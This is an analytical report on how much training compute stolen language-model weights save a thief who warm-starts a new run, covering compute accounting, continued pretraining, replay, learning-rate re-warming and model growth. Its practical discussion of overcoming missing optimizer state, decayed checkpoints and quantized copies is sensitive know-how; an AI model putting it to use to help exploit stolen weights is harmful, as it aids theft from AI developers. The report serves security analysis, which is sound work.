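# Warm-starting a new training run from stolen model weights: what it saves and where it falls short

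## What a warm start is and how to count what it saves

A warm start is a training run that begins from the weights of an already trained model. Training from scratch begins from random numbers instead. The weights of a large language model are the billions of numbers it uses to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts these numbers, and the result can be stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Developers routinely warm-start from their own older models and from models that other organisations have published. A thief with a laboratory's unpublished weights could do the same, so the theft could be valuable beyond the use of the stolen model, because the thief could train a stronger model without starting from scratch.

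The evidence on how much computation this saves is indirect, because nearly all the published measurements come from open models and from laboratories reusing their own checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights at one point in training). There is hardly any public record of thefts. The American research organisation RAND (2024) knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In autumn 2026, a Reuters story by Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, still reported only a few known cases of malicious actors taking weights.

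### The claim and the case against it

RAND argues for guarding weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: the computation, the training data and the algorithmic improvements. A thief who has the weights doesn't have to gather these again, and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, said a thief avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars and might also gain years of advantage. In letters reported by Alper, Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, warned AI companies that China could wipe out the American lead by stealing one advanced model. In *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to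 the scenario *AI 2027*, China does roughly this in early 2027 after trailing by about six months. That is a forecast, and its numbers are assumptions.

All of this concerns having and running the stolen model, and none of it establishes that the model is a good starting point for training the next one. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* comes closer to showing this, because it argues that stolen internal models could help Chinese developers create next-generation models. But the routes it names, automating AI research and producing training data, both involve running the model, so neither is a warm start.

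On the other side, Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hasty blog post, that a thief can learn the model's architecture from its weights "but not much else", so weights add little to research and development. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), argues this view more carefully. It treats algorithmic insights as the capacity to build frontier AI, which a thief can apply to one model generation after another, and weights as one instance of that capacity, which a thief can deploy at once. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made language models usable as assistants. A thief who learned of it before publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every model trained from then on.

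In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that an adversary can match trillions of dollars of investment by stealing one file. He also writes that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China without the recipe (the architecture, data, optimizer and training schedule that produced the model). These claims are compatible because he expects weights to become decisive only once a model can do AI research by itself. Even his stronger claim is therefore about running the stolen model.

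A warm start doesn't fit well into the RAND report's division between weights and insights. It uses weights to help build a new model, a role the report reserves for insights, but those weights come from one model with a particular shape and training history. Finding out whether a warm start is worth much requires comparing training runs rather than classifying it, and that requires knowing what a training run does and what it costs.

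### What a training run does and what it costs

Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. RAND's rule of thumb is four tokens for every three words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average penalty for having given too little probability to the one that actually came:

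loss = − (average of log p(actual next token))

With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 means the model gave the right token a geometric mean probability of about 13.5%. Lower loss is better. The loss falls fast at the start of pretraining and more and more slowly later, so the same improvement takes far more computation late in a run than early. A warm start skips the early part of this curve, where improvement takes less computation, and this limits how much it can save.

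For the cost of a run, practitioners use an approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each training token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

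The word "active" matters because many current models, unlike dense ones, use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture of experts (MoE), many parallel sub-networks, called experts, replace some or all of the model's large feed-forward blocks, and a small router selects a few experts for each token. *Skywork-MoE* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual mechanism. The router multiplies the token's internal representation by a weight matrix and converts the results into probabilities over the experts. It then keeps the experts with the highest probabilities (two, in this model) and adds up their outputs in proportion to those probabilities. Skywork-MoE has 146 billion weights and 16 experts, with 22 billion weights active for any one token. By the cost rule, training it takes about as much compute as training a dense model with 22 billion weights on the same text.

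The rule covers only arithmetic. Wei and colleagues estimate that a small MoE of theirs activated about 1.7 times as many weights as the corresponding dense model but needed roughly twice the processor hours for the same number of tokens, because the processors also had to exchange data about the experts. Comparisons between a dense model and an MoE can shift by this much depending on whether compute is measured in operations or hours.

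With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. Training is compute-optimal when the split gives the lowest possible loss, and a common rule of thumb for dense models is about twenty tokens per weight. Developers often deliberately use far more tokens per weight than this, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. Such a model is called overtrained. It has a low loss for its size, and each further token reduces that loss by less.

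The learning rate also matters for warm starts. It sets the size of the small step that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, takes after each batch of text to lower the loss. Developers usually raise the rate quickly to a peak and then lower it over the run. Wei and colleagues, for example, trained a dense model of 0.3 billion weights with a rate that fell gradually from a peak of 0.003 to 0.0003. Large steps move the weights further, while the small ones at the end let the model settle, and much of the visible improvement comes during this final decay. A finished model has already been through the decay, and resuming large-scale training from that point brings its own difficulties.

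Fine-tuning and distillation are easy to confuse with a warm start. Fine-tuning also begins from trained weights, but it uses a tiny fraction of the original compute to adapt a finished model to a task or a manner of answering. A warm start, as the term is used here, leads into large-scale training that should produce a stronger model overall. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, "rather than the weights themselves", as Brundage puts it in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, so it requires access to the other model's answers but not a copy of its weights.

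Most of the copying in the news is distillation. According to Alper, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of it by Chinese companies. An investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. These cases are not evidence about warm starts, but they show that a thief can also learn from a closed model without breaking into a laboratory.

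### What a stolen file contains

The file contains large tables of numbers, usually with a name for each table. For a frontier model, RAND gives its size as terabytes, and Dean's forecast uses a figure of 2 terabytes. A thief can determine the number of layers, their width and, in an MoE, the number of experts from the dimensions of the tables. Other features can't be determined from the dimensions, such as the mathematical function applied between two tables or the number of experts the router selects per token. RAND therefore writes only that the architecture "might be inferred" from the weights. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that it can't always be fully inferred, though he considered this a small obstacle compared with producing the weights oneself. A thief who only wants to run the model also has to work out the architecture, so the warm start adds no extra work here.

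Several things that a developer would have on hand when resuming its own run are usually missing:

- **The optimizer's state.** The common optimizers keep running averages for every weight, typically one of the recent adjustments and one of their squares, and use them to scale each step. This record is larger than the weights themselves. Nobody needs it to run the model, so a copy made for serving customers leaves it out. The thief must start the averages again from zero.
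- **Earlier checkpoints.** A laboratory can go back to a copy saved before the final decay of the learning rate and continue from there as if the run had never ended. A thief with only the final file cannot.
- **The training data.** The weights are the result of reading it but do not contain it in usable form. RAND notes that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a thief can assemble a substitute. The exact selection, filtering and mixture are harder to replace.
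- **The rest of the recipe.** This includes the training code, the learning-rate schedule and the record of what the laboratory tried and abandoned.

The copy that thieves are most likely to reach may also differ from the one a developer would choose to start from. A model that serves customers has been through post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and its developer may have quantized it (rounded its weights to save memory). Post-training and quantization both complicate further pretraining.

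What a thief gets depends on the break-in as much as on the weights file. Banerjee adds that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too. Dean's forecast compares 2 terabytes of weights with a single kilobyte of the most useful algorithmic information, which about a thousand employees at a leading company could probably reproduce from memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also observe that access to the weights can itself expose some of the innovations behind them. A thief is therefore unlikely to take the weights and learn nothing else. Even so, weights alone and weights with the algorithmic secrets need separate treatment, and the effect of those secrets on the value of the weights is less obvious than it looks.

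### Extra compute, total compute and the crossover point

Suppose a thief warm-starts a run and reaches some target loss. Three quantities describe the situation:

- K, the sunk compute: what the laboratory spent on training the source model.
- E, the extra compute: what the thief spends after the warm start to reach the target.
- R, the reference: what a run from scratch would spend to reach the same target.

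The saving is 1 − E/R if we count only extra compute, and 1 − (K + E)/R if we count total compute. The second figure is lower by K/R, and it is negative when producing the source model and then building on it takes more compute than training the larger model directly.

If a developer interrupts a run halfway and later resumes it perfectly, with the optimizer's state and the same data, then K and E are each half of R. The saving is 50% when counted by extra compute and zero when counted by total compute. A real warm start may save less, because something is lost in the transfer, or more, because the early training was done on a smaller model, which takes less compute.

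Wei and colleagues make the same distinction in their report on converting a dense model into an MoE. They use *sunk cost* when the developer doesn't count the earlier training, as with a model downloaded from the internet, and *cumulative cost* when the developer trained the dense model in order to convert it and so must count that training. Sunk cost applies to a thief. The laboratory spent K, and nothing the thief does can recover or increase it, so K is zero in the thief's accounts however long the stolen model took to train.

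Stealing the weights takes no compute, but it does take money. Dean uses RAND's categories of attacker, which allow up to $10 million for a standard operation by a state's hackers and up to $1 billion for a top-priority one. Nevo put the cost of GPT-4's training compute at $78 million, so a theft at the upper end of the state range could have cost more than that compute, at least at 2023 prices. The money also buys the use of the stolen model, so only part of it counts toward the warm start, and there is no obvious way to divide it.

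Analysts need to convert published savings based on total compute before applying them to a thief. A laboratory that reports a modest saving on this basis is assessing whether to train a small model first on the way to a large one. The thief's saving from the same run is higher by K/R. Savings based on extra compute need no conversion.

Even with zero sunk cost, a warm start may save nothing. A warm-started run has a lower loss at first, but a run from scratch often improves faster and may catch up. The crossover point is the amount of extra training at which it catches up. The warm start gives the better model only if the training budget is below that point. Wei and colleagues suspected that the run from scratch caught up in their case because the converted model's experts started out identical and did not easily become different from one another. Their rule of thumb is to train from scratch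 once the budget for the MoE reaches twice the budget used to train the dense model.

The crossover point therefore shows how large a successor can be before the stolen weights stop being useful, which neither percentage shows. It is hard to locate precisely because the two loss curves run almost parallel near it, so a small change in the learning rate or the data can move it a long way. In many experiments the budget also ran out before the curves met, which gives only a lower limit on the crossover point.

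Researchers also often reverse the procedure above, holding compute equal and comparing losses. A difference of 0.02 in loss, for example, is hard to interpret until someone converts it into the extra compute a run from scratch would need to close the gap, which can be large late in training. Two models with equal loss may also differ in what they can do, particularly if they learned from different data.

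All these counts cover a single training run and leave out the experiments that precede it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported $5.6 million of compute for the final run of its model V3 and said that the sum excluded earlier research and trial runs; analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the hardware serves many models, but the gap is wide enough to matter. A warm start reduces the cost of the final run but does little for a developer who doesn't yet know how to conduct one.

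### What the saving is measured against

So far R has stood for "a run from scratch", but the thief has more than one alternative to a warm start, and R differs between them.

Most experiments compare a warm start with training from scratch under the *old recipe*, the one used to train the source model. This isolates the effect of the starting point, but a thief would seldom train from scratch that way, because methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a threefold gain each year. Aschenbrenner uses nearly the same rate in *Situational Awareness*, half an order of magnitude a year. At that pace, a model trained with last year's methods has only a third as much *effective compute* (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the recipe that uses it) as one trained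 with today's methods and the same number of operations.

A stricter test thus compares the stolen weights with training from scratch under the best current recipe. A thief who steals the recipe too can use it to continue training from the stolen weights, but it also reduces the compute needed to train without them. If the improvements work equally well on old weights and on random ones, both runs need less compute by the same proportion, and the percentage saved stays the same. If some of the improvements need a new architecture, which old weights cannot easily take on, the run from scratch gains more and the weights lose value. The average improvement of threefold a year doesn't show which of these happens, because it combines changes to data, optimizer and architecture. It also comes from a period that ended in 2023.

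The remaining alternative is a warm start from the *best open-weight model*, the best model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. The thief can get it today without a break-in. Banerjee argues of stolen weights in general that if open models are only a few months behind the frontier, frontier weights have little marginal value.

Whether open models are that close is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee lists near-frontier performance among the reasons American firms adopt Chinese open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, concedes that it trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but claims to beat some advanced closed models at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.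 Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a Moonshot base model. Anysphere's choice is better evidence than Moonshot's claims about its own product, because Anysphere is in a competitive market and had money at stake when it judged open weights a good enough place to start.

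The margin would be larger for an unreleased model, which may be well ahead of anything the public can use. Even then, the warm start saves the thief only the training that separates the stolen model from the best public one, not all the training from random weights.

### One run, several savings

In this invented example, a thief steals a dense model with 50 billion weights that a laboratory trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the cost rule, the sunk compute K is 6 × 50 billion × 15 trillion, or 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The thief enlarges the model to 100 billion weights and trains it on 6 trillion more tokens, so E is 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a model of 100 billion weights from scratch to the same loss as the enlarged model, using the laboratory's old recipe, would take 15 trillion tokens, or 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

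Suppose also that the best current recipe is 2.5 times as efficient as the old one, which is about ten months of progress if efficiency triples each year, and that the thief's enlarged model can use none of the improvements. A run from scratch with the current recipe then reaches the same loss with 3.6 × 10²⁴. Suppose, too, that a warm start from the best open-weight model reaches that loss with 4.5 × 10²⁴.

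| What is counted | Compared with | Compute, in 10²⁴ operations | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra compute | From scratch, old recipe | 3.6 against 9.0 | 60% |
| Total compute | From scratch, old recipe | 8.1 against 9.0 | 10% |
| Extra compute | From scratch, best current recipe | 3.6 against 3.6 | none |
| Extra compute | Warm start from an open-weight model | 3.6 against 4.5 | 20% |

Every row describes the same run, so someone could truthfully report a saving of 60% or no saving at all, depending on how they count it.

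The saving also depends on whether the planned run goes past the crossover point. Suppose the enlarged model and a model trained from scratch with the old recipe reach equal loss after 40 trillion tokens each, or 24 × 10²⁴ operations. A thief who plans to train for 50 trillion tokens then gains nothing from the stolen weights, even compared with the old recipe. The 60% figure applies only to a shorter run.

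Which row applies depends on who is using the weights. The 10% applies only to the laboratory, because no one else paid for the source model. For anyone else, the saving should be measured against the cheapest alternative available to them. A leading developer that already knows the current recipe would save nothing on this run by stealing the weights. A developer that knows only the old recipe would otherwise start from the open-weight model, so the theft saves it 20%. A thief would save 60% only if it had neither the current recipe nor a usable open model, which is unlikely while good open models are free to download.

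The zero in the third row is as fragile as the 60%, because it depends on the assumption that old weights can use none of the newer methods. If half of the 2.5-fold gain (a factor of about 1.6) carried over to the enlarged model, its extra compute would fall from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to about 2.3 × 10²⁴, and the leading developer would save more than a third.

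## Continuing to train the weights at the same size

The simplest warm start is continued pretraining, which keeps the model's architecture unchanged and trains it on more text, still to predict the next token. Because the number of active weights stays the same, each additional token takes as much compute as it did in the original run, so the compute used in the two runs can be compared by counting tokens.

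If someone just loads the weights and trains on new text, the model usually either hardly learns the new text or learns it and forgets the old. To avoid both problems, developers have to choose a checkpoint, a learning rate, the new data and the share of old data to mix in.

Much of the controlled evidence on these choices comes from Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained models of 405 million and about 10 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection from 2020. They then continued training both models on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer and more carefully filtered English collection, and separately continued the smaller model on 200 billion tokens of German web text. They reset the optimizer's state at the switch, as a thief would have to. *Data Schedules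 and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) still describes their combination of methods as common.

### The procedure

Developers prefer to continue training from a checkpoint saved before the final decay of the learning rate. Many now plan for this with a schedule in which the rate rises, stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. *CoPeP* (2026), a benchmark for continued pretraining of protein models, discards the previous run's decay phase at each update and resumes from the checkpoint saved just before it. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek also used a checkpoint from before the decay when it continued training its V2 model for 6 trillion tokens. A run resumed this way continues at the same learning rate. A thief will probably have a checkpoint saved after the decay, and would need to change the rate to continue training.

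By the end of a typical schedule, the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak or less. If training continues at that rate, the loss on old text hardly moves and the loss on new text falls slowly. The loss curve looks normal, but the run is wasting compute. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore raised the rate back to its original peak over the first 1% of the new run, then let it decay again (re-warming and re-decaying). These models reached a clearly lower loss on the new data than models kept at the low rate, and also a lower loss than models kept at the high rate without a second decay.

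Re-warming makes the loss on old text jump, and some of that jump is unrelated to the new data. When Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed a model and continued training on the Pile itself, the loss on the Pile still rose by as much as 0.1, or 0.2 when they raised the learning rate to twice its original peak. The models were slow to recover. With SlimPajama as the new data, the same two settings raised the loss on the Pile by 0.35 and 0.45.

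A very sharp loss spike in the first steps is less serious than a loss that never comes back down. Ibrahim and colleagues saw such a spike when they started at the peak learning rate instead of raising the rate gradually, but after 50 billion tokens the loss was nearly the same either way. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, saw a similar spike that grew with the learning rate, although the higher rates still ended at a lower loss. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026), which describes continued pretraining of open models at the e-commerce company, reports that Qwen3-4B-Base diverged at higher rates and its loss never came back down.

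Developers usually find the right learning rate with short pilot runs, which a thief could also afford. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continued pretraining at two model sizes, describes a separate pilot for each. But the pilot has to resemble the real run. In *Replay on Demand* (2026), a pilot with small batches pointed to a rate of 0.00001, while tuning for the full configuration led to a peak rate twelve times as high.

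*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) advises against re-warming the learning rate. The researchers continued training a 15-billion-weight model that their company, NVIDIA, had trained on 8 trillion tokens. They got the best results by starting at the low learning rate where the original training ended and decaying it to a hundredth of that. All three schedules they tried with a warm-up lowered accuracy.

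The results of Parmar and colleagues conflict less with those of Ibrahim and colleagues than they seem to, because the two groups tested different conditions. The highest rate that Parmar and colleagues tried was one and a half times the final one, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues went up tenfold. Parmar and colleagues also used mostly old data, and their standard run of 300 billion tokens was under 4% of the original training. In a short run with little new to learn, the benefit of a higher rate may never make up for the jump in loss it causes, which fits the slow recovery on unchanged Pile data. A thief who wants to teach the model a lot of new material over a long run has more reason to re-warm. But even then, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), although further training needs a higher rate than the one pretraining ended on, too high a rate damages general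 abilities even if the developer mixes in old data.

**Replay**, which means mixing in some of the original kind of data, limits forgetting. Without it, the 10-billion-weight model's loss on the Pile rose from 1.75 to 1.98 while it learned SlimPajama. With 5% replay, the loss on the Pile ended at 1.79, and the loss on SlimPajama was 2.00 either way. Switching to German caused more forgetting. The smaller model's loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56 without replay, but only to 2.33 with 25% replay. Its loss on German text was 1.11 without replay and 1.16 with it.

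Forgetting doesn't show in the training loss, which keeps falling as the model learns the new text. To detect it, a developer has to measure the loss on a held-out sample of old text throughout the run. A thief would first have to assemble that sample.

Replay also takes compute. If a fraction ρ of the tokens is old, then training on N new tokens requires N/(1 − ρ) tokens in all:

- 5% replay adds about 5% to the run.
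- 20% replay adds 25%.
- 30% replay, the share Ibrahim and colleagues report for DeepSeek's continuation of V2, adds 43%.

More replay isn't always better. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, 20% replay kept every group of general benchmarks within 1.2 points of the starting checkpoint through 65 billion tokens, and 40% replay gave no clear benefit over 20%.

Kotha and Liang found that replay can also help a model learn the *new* material. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from a target domain (mathematics, code or instruction following). Without replay, a run would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much target data, depending on the domain, to reach the same loss. The benefit disappeared once they put three quarters of the target data into the original training. Because they used so little target data, the result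 applies more to teaching a model a rare skill than to a thief training on trillions of new tokens.

The replayed text doesn't have to come from the original training data, which is a more useful result for a thief. When Kotha and Liang trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, they replayed SlimPajama because Meta hasn't released its own training data, and accuracy on questions in Basque rose by up to 2%. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest replaying text generated by the model itself, but they didn't test this.

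The gain from further training depends a lot on the choice of data. Parmar and colleagues measured a model's average accuracy on four benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics in several languages and programming. The model scored 48.9 at the start and 51.5 after another 300 billion tokens of the original mixture. Adding a small set of question-and-answer examples from the start of the new training gave 53.4, and adding the same set only for the last 50 billion tokens gave 54.3. With better weighting of the sources and a better-timed switch, the score reached 56.1. Well over half of the total gain therefore came from choosing and ordering the data. Some of it may also reflect practice at answering questions, since the added examples resemble the tests more than ordinary web text does.

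Scarce data causes a different failure. Shopify's developers had limited text for their search task, and the search results got worse late in the constant-rate phase. They therefore started the final decay from an earlier checkpoint. A thief who watched only the training loss could easily miss the decline in search results.

### What a continuation saves

Ibrahim and colleagues compared their continued models with models trained from scratch on both collections together. The results for the 10-billion-weight model were:

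| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile only, 300 billion tokens | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| SlimPajama only, 300 billion tokens | 2.08 | 2.05 | 2.07 |
| Pile, then 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| The same with 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Both from scratch, 600 billion tokens | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

With replay, the continued model reached a loss within 0.02 of that of the model trained from scratch, using half as many tokens after the warm start. A thief would save a little under 50% of the tokens at equal loss, because closing the 0.02 gap would take some more training.

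For a thief with a budget of only 300 billion tokens, training from scratch on SlimPajama would have given a worse result than continuing from the stolen weights, even on SlimPajama's own text (2.05 against 2.00). On this data, the crossover point therefore lies beyond 300 billion further tokens, as many as the source model was originally trained on, but the experiment doesn't show how far beyond.

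The two models had similar losses but different scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The model trained from scratch scored 37.8% and the continued one 28.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the two were almost level (48.0 and 47.7). Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the MMLU gap comes from the limited amount of training data, and they point to later work in which MMLU scores improved during continued pretraining. They also ran each configuration only once, so the gap may partly be chance. Even so, a matched average loss doesn't prove that a continued model has caught up on every ability.

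Parmar and colleagues had no model trained from scratch for comparison, so their figures show that a heavily trained model can still improve, but not what percentage continued training saves over starting from scratch.

### What a stolen copy changes

**Weights saved after the decay.** Re-warming the learning rate undoes part of what the final decay achieved. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) compares source models with different amounts of decay. The less decayed ones reached a lower final loss on the new data, with or without re-warming. The paper recommends that developers of open models publish less decayed versions, as do Kotha and Liang.

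The size of the penalty is harder to establish. Kotha and Liang compared training a model on its target domain within one uninterrupted schedule with doing so in a separate second stage that started from decayed weights with a fresh optimizer. The uninterrupted schedule used the target data 2.77 to 9.92 times as efficiently. Part of that advantage came from the shape of the schedule, since the uninterrupted run kept the learning rate constant for most of training and the two-stage run did not. The target data was also only 4 million tokens, which leaves little time to recover from a bad start.

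For a long continuation, the table above is a better guide. Ibrahim and colleagues started from fully decayed weights with an empty optimizer and still came within 0.02 of the full run. Despite these two handicaps, the saving was nearly half. But the model they started from had been trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the penalty could be different for a frontier model trained on many trillions.

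**The missing optimizer state matters least.** Parmar and colleagues found a negligible difference in accuracy between loading the old state and starting with an empty one. When Ibrahim and colleagues reset the state in runs that kept a constant learning rate, the loss rose sharply and then recovered immediately.

This is because the optimizer multiplies its running averages by a fixed factor β at each step, so they reflect roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, or about 10 and 20 steps for the common values of 0.9 and 0.95. The 300-billion-token runs of Ibrahim and colleagues had more than 130,000 steps, so rebuilding the averages takes a tiny fraction of the run.

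Training an assistant on plain text again can damage what its developer added after pretraining. The closest evidence is in *Thomson*, where continued pretraining weakened the models' ability to handle long texts. The developers first recovered this ability with a dedicated training stage. They later found they could drop that stage, because merging models and then training on preferred and rejected answers and with reinforcement learning largely restored it.

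Kotha and Liang found that replay can help here too. When they trained the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B on examples of web browsing, mixing in ordinary instruction-following data improved its browsing success by up to 4.5%. This was fine-tuning, with far less data than a warm start would use.

There seems to be no published measurement of how trillions of tokens of further pretraining affect a heavily post-trained model. It is reasonable to assume that the thief would have to repeat much of the post-training afterwards. If the developer spent a lot on reinforcement learning, having to repeat it could make the model less worth stealing. The thief could instead skip the further pretraining and only fine-tune, which keeps the abilities gained in post-training but gives up the warm start.

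**Reduced precision.** A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values, usually multiplied by a factor shared with neighbouring weights. The optimizer's steps are often smaller than the gaps between those values, so rounding would cancel them. The thief therefore has to copy the weights into a finer format before training. Copying doesn't restore the lost precision, but training can correct the rounding errors as it does other small errors in the weights.

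Rounding the weights to 8 bits is probably only a minor problem for further training, since developers now train in 8-bit formats. DeepSeek used one for both weights and activations (the intermediate results) when training V3.1. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a coding model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, describes continued pretraining in an 8-bit format, during which perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell steadily. Neither case tests training that starts from a coarsely rounded 4-bit copy, and no one appears to have measured how much training it would take to repair one.

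On this evidence, none of the four defects seems to prevent a thief from continuing to train the weights. A thief can make up for the missing optimizer state with very little compute and can probably recover from the decay in a long run. The effects of post-training and coarse rounding are less certain.

### How DeepSeek and Moonshot continued their own models

The token counts of a continuation show how much it can save. Let D₀ be the number of tokens in the original training and D₁ the number added afterwards. If the continuation works as well as one uninterrupted run on all the tokens, a run from scratch needs D₀ + D₁ tokens to match it, and the thief's saving is

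saving = D₀ / (D₀ + D₁)

This figure is optimistic because it assumes that nothing is lost at the restart and that a new run would use the old recipe.

DeepSeek built V3.1 by training the base checkpoint of V3, the version without post-training, on another 839 billion tokens. It used 630 billion in a phase with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 209 billion in a phase with texts of up to 128,000. The figure for V3's original training is less reliable. *DeepSeek V3.1 Base*, a reseller's page, gives 14.8 trillion tokens for V3.1, but that number probably describes the training of V3.

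Moonshot reportedly made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, roughly as many as K2 had been trained on. Both token counts are unconfirmed.

| Continuation | Original tokens | Further tokens | Further as share of original | Saving if nothing is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 to V3.1 | 14.8 trillion (reseller's figure) | 0.84 trillion | 6% | 95% |
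| Parmar and colleagues, longest run | 8 trillion | 1 trillion | 13% | 89% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 0.3 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 100% | 50% |
| Kimi K2 to K2.5 (unconfirmed) | about 15 trillion | about 15 trillion | about 100% | about 50% |

The 95% saving means that reaching V3.1 from V3 takes about a twentieth of the compute needed to train V3.1 from scratch. But a thief who stole V3 would already have a model close to V3.1, so the saving is mostly work the thief didn't need to repeat. A shorter period of further training gives a larger percentage saving but usually improves the model less.

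DeepSeek's benchmarks don't show how much training on the 839 billion tokens improved the model. Without its step-by-step reasoning mode, V3.1 solved 66.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, compared with 45.4% for a version of V3 from a few months earlier. On a revised version of MMLU, the score rose only from 90.5% to 91.8%. DeepSeek credits post-training for the improvement in using tools and acting as an agent, so the larger gain is weak evidence of what continued pretraining contributed.

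DeepSeek may also have started from an earlier copy of V3 that a thief would lack. It describes the two phases as tenfold and 3.3-fold enlargements of phases that V3 had already gone through, which suggests, but doesn't quite confirm, that it went back to a copy saved before them. The compute is also somewhat more than 6% of the original, because the rule used to estimate it leaves out the extra work of relating distant parts of very long texts to one another.

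If the reported Kimi figures are right, K2.5 was a second full training run. A thief who wanted to do the same with stolen weights would need about as much compute as the laboratory spent on the original model, so the theft would save at most half the compute of the two runs combined. That saving could still be very large, but it would help a developer with a frontier laboratory's resources far more than a small group with a few hundred processors, which could only carry out updates that need far less compute.

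Moonshot's decision is some evidence that a warm start can be worthwhile even when the new run is as long as the old one. The evidence is limited because Moonshot had its own data, its full recipe and probably earlier checkpoints.

### What stays fixed

Continued training doesn't change the model's size or architecture, however long it lasts. The model takes as much compute to run as before, and the thief can't use methods that need a different tokenizer or attention mechanism without also changing the model.

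Parmar and colleagues found that returns shrank within a single series of runs. The first 100 billion tokens raised average accuracy by 6.1 points, the next 200 billion by 1.1 and the next 700 billion by 0.7. They suspected that the model was rereading too many of the same documents. When they chose documents similar to their question-and-answer examples for the last part of the run, accuracy rose by another 1.1 points. Better data can therefore postpone the slowdown, although a model with a long history of training may also learn less from each new token.

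A model's size also limits how much further training can improve it. In the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, a 405-million-weight model trained from scratch on both the Pile and SlimPajama did no better on either than same-size models trained on that collection alone, despite training on twice as many tokens. The 10-billion-weight model trained on both did better on each, with a loss of 1.72 against 1.75 on the Pile and 2.02 against 2.05 on SlimPajama. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater capacity, which further training at the same size cannot supply.

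## Enlarging a model by adding layers and width

A thief who wants more capacity than the stolen model has can use its weights to build a larger one. In model growth, a developer copies the weights of a trained model, called the seed, into a bigger network, fills the remaining positions, usually with more copies of those weights, and trains the result. The enlarged model needs more compute per token, in both training and use, so growth is worthwhile only if training the seed further with the same compute would achieve less.

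### Adding layers

Nearly all large language models pass each token's internal representation through a sequence of layers. A layer doesn't replace the representation it receives but adds a correction to it:

new h = h + F(h)

Here h is the representation, a long list of numbers, and F is the layer's own computation. Developers usually double a model's depth by copying its layers in one of two orders. For a model with four layers:

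- **Stacking** repeats the whole sequence: 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4.
- **Interposition** repeats each layer in place: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4.

Neither method is function-preserving, so the enlarged model doesn't give quite the same outputs as the seed. But the damage is small in current designs, because a repeated layer only adds a second, similar correction. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage on a mixture of experts with about 3 billion weights. Doubling its layers by interposition lowered its average benchmark score from 40.1 to 39.4. In an older design, which rescales the representation after the addition instead of before F, the same operation lowered the score from 37.4 to 29.1, the level of guessing.

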